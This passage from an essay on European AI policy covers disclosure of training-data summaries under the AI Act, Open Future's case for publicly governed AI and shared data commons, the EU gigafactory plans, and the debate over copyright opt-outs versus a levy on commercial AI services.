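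By early December 2026 the tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. The number of missing summaries had risen, but the share of listed models with a summary hardly changed (66% in August, 63% in December). The lab had also said in August that it would start treating some closely related models as separate, so the rise doesn't show that compliance got worse. Developers may publish one summary for several models if the contents are identical, so some of the 46 may be in dispute.

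Most of the highest grades went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, which are small developers that work in the open. The leading labs did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. Google and Mistral have now published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, two of the models that Warso and Keller had complained about, and both summaries got a C for usefulness. Phi-4 is at the bottom of the table even though anyone can download it, so releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good summary.

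### What the AI Office has done

In August 2026, the AI Office sent requests for information that dealt partly with these summaries. According to Euractiv, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. The recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

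Mätzler notes that the office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. On 16 November, it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, the Dublin tracker still listed the investigation of summaries as under way, and no fine over a summary had been made public. The office may get more time to impose one. Under draft rules reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

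The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data. The European Commission may revise the template, and it promised in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) to explore further ways for rightsholders to get the information they need.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

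Some researchers doubt that better summaries would achieve much. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare the goals of disclosure laws with what they make companies disclose. The EU and Californian rules for these models mostly call for descriptions of data. People who want to know whether a developer used their own work or personal data need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets them submit a document and get a yes or no answer. The Commission's voluntary procedure for asking about a domain is a weak form of this. Making it compulsory would probably help individual rightsholders more than a longer list of sites would.

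False summaries are another problem, because outsiders can rarely verify a description by testing the model. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Shen and colleagues expect that checks may have to start with complaints from data workers or suppliers, so the whistleblower tool could matter more than any field in the template.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them. Crawlers can favour older, well-linked sites in English, and the public doesn't know how the big labs' crawlers select sites. Orr also thinks that documents written afterwards make messy decisions look orderly. This criticism applies more to the official template than to the blueprint, which covered how crawlers select pages and the reasons for the filters. But Orr does not expect more detail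 of the present kind to bring accountability, and many companies resist disclosing even the current level of detail. xAI challenged California's disclosure law as a forced release of trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

Open Future shares some of these doubts. In their December 2025 post, Warso and Keller conceded that summaries might not tell individuals enough to enforce their rights, but they saw another use for the summaries. If all the big developers train on the same public data, their lists of top domains should be nearly identical, and publishing the lists would make this public.

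Nobody has been able to test that prediction. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawls, and the leading labs' poor usefulness grades in December give little reason to think this has changed. Even complete lists would be hard to compare under the present template. Two companies with identical data could publish different lists if one counted bytes and the other tokens. Pages that came through Common Crawl would not appear on either list.

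Warso and Keller still argue that if the models all depend on the same public body of knowledge, lawmakers should spend less effort on fitting data collection into copyright law and more on sharing the resulting value fairly, so that people can afford to keep producing that knowledge. Open Future proposes a levy for this reason.

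## Public AI and the funding of shared knowledge

Open Future wants part of the levy to pay for public AI, meaning AI that governments treat as infrastructure, with public access, purposes and control. Both the levy and public AI address the worry that a few companies turn publicly available knowledge into commercial products, while the public neither controls the products nor shares the income. This worry became concrete in June 2026, when European users suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Fable model under US export controls.

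### What makes AI public

Open Future set out its idea of public AI in a white paper with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and a researcher at Oxford. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) judges a project by its public attributes, functions and control. A project has public attributes if people can freely access it, usually through open licences or open standards, and public functions if it serves goals that the market neglects. It is under public control if the public oversees, funds or produces it. The paper requires control as well because an open model can serve purely private ends and a closed one can do public good. The state doesn't have to own the project, since it can also direct private and civic partners.

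Few projects, if any, fully meet this standard, mainly because most depend on commercial computing. The authors therefore rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness".

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share openly | PyTorch, a software library from Meta |
| 2 | Company platforms with a public purpose | Hugging Face |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories |
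| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings |
| 5 | Complete open systems built on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Complete open systems built on public computers | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

A higher level doesn't always mean more public control. The authors rate control as moderate to high for the supercomputers at level 3, but low for the computing behind OLMo at level 5. OLMo ranks higher because it is a complete system. A project can also change levels between releases. The authors put OLMo at level 5 because the institute trained it on Google's computers, but they also report that the institute trained the 2024 release on LUMI, a publicly funded European supercomputer.

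### Where Apertus belongs

Apertus, the Swiss model with one of the best training-data summaries, is a good test of the gradient. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zürich, built it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025.

| Criterion | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Public attributes | Open weights and a detailed account of the training data | High |
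| Public functions | Anyone can build on it, but public services still have to put it to use | Moderate |
| Public control | Public institutions developed it | Moderate to high |
| Computing | The national centre's own supercomputer, which uses Nvidia chips | Public, except for the chips |
| Data | Largely web pages, without those whose owners opted out | Well documented, but not governed as a commons |

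This puts Apertus at level 6, next to Alia. Arguably, though, level 6 requires public data as well as public computers, and nobody governs the open web on the public's behalf. The gradient also doesn't measure quality. Keller reports in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) that the smaller version of Apertus roughly matched GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, on a Dutch test of factual knowledge.

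### Computing, data and a capstone model

The white paper recommends action on computing, data and models together. Governments would work out who needs how much computing, then give universities and fully open projects time on public supercomputers. Public bodies would support shared datasets, with rules to stop companies from taking the value and giving nothing back. These resources would support a "capstone model", a fully open model almost as capable as the best proprietary ones, along with smaller models for particular fields.

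A public institution, or a network of them, would coordinate the work. The paper discusses a British AI corporation modelled on the BBC and a "CERN for AI", but doesn't choose between them. It also leaves out the economics of deployment, because these depend on the country or region. This is a serious omission because the paper's intended readers, policymakers and funders, need to know what a capstone model would cost to build and run.

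The capstone model also fits poorly with the accompanying advice that governments should stay out of the race between commercial labs and treat AI as a "normal technology". A public model can stay near the frontier only if its developers keep up with those labs.

In the January policy brief *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) reply that being first matters less than it did. They point to DeepSeek and K2-Think as capable models built with relatively limited resources, helped by techniques such as distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger one. They concede that matching the best commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. Distillation lets developers follow the leaders with fewer resources, but it requires access to a stronger model, which its owner may refuse. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommends that the EU give up on leading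 the race to artificial general intelligence and pursue an alternative, with more work on safety and reliability.

### What Open Future asked of the EU

The January brief applies these ideas to the EU's investment plans. It calls for the EU to fund a family of permanently open, democratically governed models at or near the frontier. Existing support is small by comparison. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open multilingual models, received nearly €40 million for three years, while Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83% of it with US providers.

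They also want a European data commons, run by the "data labs" that the EU is setting up at its AI Factories. Under their proposal, the European Commission would confirm that the TDM exception covers AI training and that researchers may share the datasets they prepare under it.

The brief's third target is the AI gigafactories, up to five data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Tarkowski and Sieker say only a handful of labs worldwide regularly need that much computing power for training, and that Mistral is the only European candidate. They therefore propose that each gigafactory serve many companies, universities and public bodies, store open datasets and models, and run models for users who lack the equipment.

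The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 met some of these demands. It includes proposed laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI, as well as an Open Source Strategy. In Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026), Tarkowski and Aditya Singh welcome the strategy's support for "open source first" purchasing by public bodies and its plan to help maintain essential software. It also backs open frontier models.

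Tarkowski and Singh's main complaint is that the strategy is mostly limited to code. The Commission had first planned a strategy for "open digital ecosystems", and its call for evidence defined digital commons to include data, design and content. The final version leaves out projects such as Wikimedia, OpenStreetMap and shared scientific datasets. They warn that Europe could end up with capable open models that depend on data outside European control. The Commission has a separate Data Union Strategy, which they say points in the right direction, so part of the problem is coordination.

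### Who will use the gigafactories

The EU's headline figure of €200 billion for AI investment includes a €150 billion pledge from the European AI Champions Initiative, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026). The EU's AI gigafactories also depend on private money. In Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), Warso explains that the EU will promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories instead of paying to build them. This commitment will be worth up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match it. For infrastructure that costs €3 billion, the EU and the states could together guarantee about €1 billion in sales. The operator would have to find customers for the rest.

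Like Tarkowski and Sieker, the Commission had to deal with a shortage of large European customers, but it chose a different solution. Its tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to be "anchor customers", and the services they run there may be exempt from some of the sovereignty conditions. A site can therefore open with mostly American customers, but bidders that rely on a few large customers must plan to attract a wider range over time. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028.

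Warso also questions whether Europe should build on this scale before it knows what its developers will need. She acknowledges that Open Future has itself called for using public purchasing to steer private investment. Bids were due on 12 November, and the first selections should follow in early 2027, so the main customers are not yet known.

Others share her doubts. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* asks who besides Mistral would commit to large-scale training, and reports that 18 members of the European Parliament warned about dependence on a single chip supplier. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* adds that even if Europe pooled the demand of its labs and start-ups, it could still subsidise the companies it wants to rely on less. That objection also applies to Open Future's multi-client model. The white paper's partial answer is to attach conditions,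 such as openness, to public computing time.

Public models also need users. In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) recommend starting with documented needs and accepting that AI is sometimes the wrong tool. Open Future cites a June 2026 white paper from Europeana, the European platform for digitised culture, as a sign that museums, libraries and archives are interested. But their interest doesn't show that their staff or visitors would choose a public model over a more capable commercial one.

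### The opt-out from AI training

European developers of public models rely on the text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, while Article 4 covers everyone else but lets rightsholders opt out. In February 2025, Keller told the UK government that the EU approach was a "sensible balance" (*Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Many rightsholders denied that the exception covered generative AI, but the European Parliament accepted in March 2026 that it does, as Keller notes in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026).

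Opting out is difficult in practice. Many publishers use robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid. The file doesn't help a photographer whose pictures also appear on other people's sites. It also works poorly for a publisher that wants to appear in search results but not in training data. Keller edits a draft vocabulary for such choices at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. A shared vocabulary would let publishers state in machine-readable form which uses they accept, but it couldn't force crawlers to comply.

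In Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), Keller analysed 432 responses to a Commission consultation on copyright. He used a language model to classify them and advises readers to treat the counts as orders of magnitude. By his count, 151 responses called the present opt-out signals broken, but only 13 endorsed the IETF's work, and almost all of those came from technology companies and their lobby groups. Keller doesn't mention in the analysis that he edits the IETF's vocabulary.

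Open Future's CommonsDB registry helps developers find material they can use without negotiating. The organisation has also worked on a European Books Data Commons, a shared source of digitised books for AI training.

### A levy on commercial AI services

Keller combined the opt-out with a levy in Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* (2023) and developed the levy more fully in *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025). Companies would pay a share of their revenue from commercial AI services based on models trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators and other rightsholders, public service media, cultural heritage institutions, open content platforms and public AI.

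The duty to pay would begin when a company puts a service on the market. Keller argues that nobody knows at the training stage what a model will earn, and that tracing the earnings back to individual works is hardly possible. Starting the duty there would also protect research and open-source development, because a university that published a model would owe nothing, while a company that sold a chatbot based on it would pay.

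In Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, Keller sets three conditions for any such levy. The money must reach people and institutions outside the copyright system, some of it must pay for public AI, and research and open models must be exempt. He concedes that the levy alone couldn't fund public AI.

Keller wrote in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that the proposal needed more work on the rate and the division of the proceeds. He has also left open how much should go to other countries, whose people produced much of the training data. The revenue base needs more detail too, such as how much of the price of an office subscription counts as AI revenue when a company adds an AI assistant to it.

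### GPT-NL and the right to refuse

By 2026 Keller wanted the levy to replace the opt-out, having earlier wanted to combine the two. Rightsholders would lose the right to refuse AI training under Article 4 and gain a right to payment that they could not sign away. His main example is GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that the research organisation TNO and its public-sector partners have been developing since 2023. They use only material in the public domain, openly licensed or specifically licensed to them. They exclude the open web and even Wikipedia, whose licence they fear might oblige them to release the model as open source.

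GPT-NL has performed poorly so far. Edwin Rijgersberg, a former project leader for one of its partners, compared its results on four Dutch tests with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three beat it on every test, and on factual knowledge it did little better than guessing. Keller added the smaller version of Apertus to the comparison, and it beat GPT-NL on all four tests despite having fewer parameters and no special focus on Dutch. GPT-NL's developers had fewer than 55 billion tokens of Dutch text, while a single EU-funded collection of web pages contains more than 150 billion.

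Keller acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in other ways and GPT-NL was unfinished. The results suggest that relying on permission alone produces a weaker model. They are weaker evidence for abolishing the opt-out, because the developers of Apertus removed pages whose owners had opted out and still built the better model. Keller's case against the opt-out depends more on the legal uncertainty and extra work it creates for European developers.

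Keller's argument about money is stronger. The Dutch news publishers that gave their archives to GPT-NL's developers received no payment in advance. Contributors will share half of the model's net licence revenue, which will be worth little if few customers want the model. Keller points out that this already resembles a levy, with a common fund and payments that depend on revenue. Unlike a contract, which binds only the developers who sign it, a law could also reach the large companies that make most of the money.

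### Licensing, consent and other ways to pay

Most rightsholders want to keep control over their works. Keller counted 72 consultation respondents who wanted to exclude generative AI from the TDM exception, so that developers would need a licence for training. On payment, 125 preferred direct licensing and 76 collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many rightsholders. Only seven, including Open Future, supported a statutory levy on AI providers.

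Large publishers and studios point to the deals they have made as proof that licensing works. Keller replies that nothing prevents rightsholders from negotiating collectively today, but that AI companies have had little reason to pay while the legal risk of training on public content is low. He thinks licensing mostly benefits rightsholders large enough to negotiate. He makes an exception for music and audiovisual works, where he thinks licensing may suit creators better. He would also let rightsholders set conditions when an AI service retrieves their work to answer a question.

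Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on AI and copyright, proposed an interim fee of 5–7% of AI companies' annual global revenue in his 2025 draft report. Keller welcomed the aim but objected that Voss hadn't defined whose revenue counted or which activities it came from. In the final report, adopted in March 2026, Parliament favoured voluntary collective licensing and opposed a global training licence in return for a flat-rate payment. Keller's levy resembles the licence Parliament opposed, since it would also let every developer train without individual permission in return for a standard contribution.

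Another option is statutory licensing, in which the law permits the use and guarantees payment to copyright owners. A December study for the European Parliament (2025) preferred this to opt-outs and licensing markets, although it doesn't represent Parliament's official position. An Indian government paper from the same month also links payment to revenue, but sends the money only to registered rightsholders. Under Keller's plan, authors would have to share the proceeds with libraries, broadcasters and public AI projects, even though it is the authors who give up a right. He replies that developers used far more than professionals' work, and that professionals also benefit from the institutions the levy would support.

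Some AI companies support a levy too. Mistral's chief executive called for one (ITPro, *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*), and the company told the Commission that a levy should cover initial training while licences cover later uses. A levy would give Mistral legal certainty and require its larger American rivals to pay as well.

COMMUNIA and Creative Commons want a levy on commercial AI systems but, unlike Open Future, would keep the opt-out, even though Open Future's founders help lead both organisations. The two organisations' version would raise money for shared knowledge without forcing anyone to take part in training, though developers would still have to deal with unreliable opt-out signals. Keller says he doesn't want to strip creators of agency, but the control he offers them applies only after training. Under his plan, a novelist who doesn't want any company to train on her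 books, whatever it pays, could not refuse.
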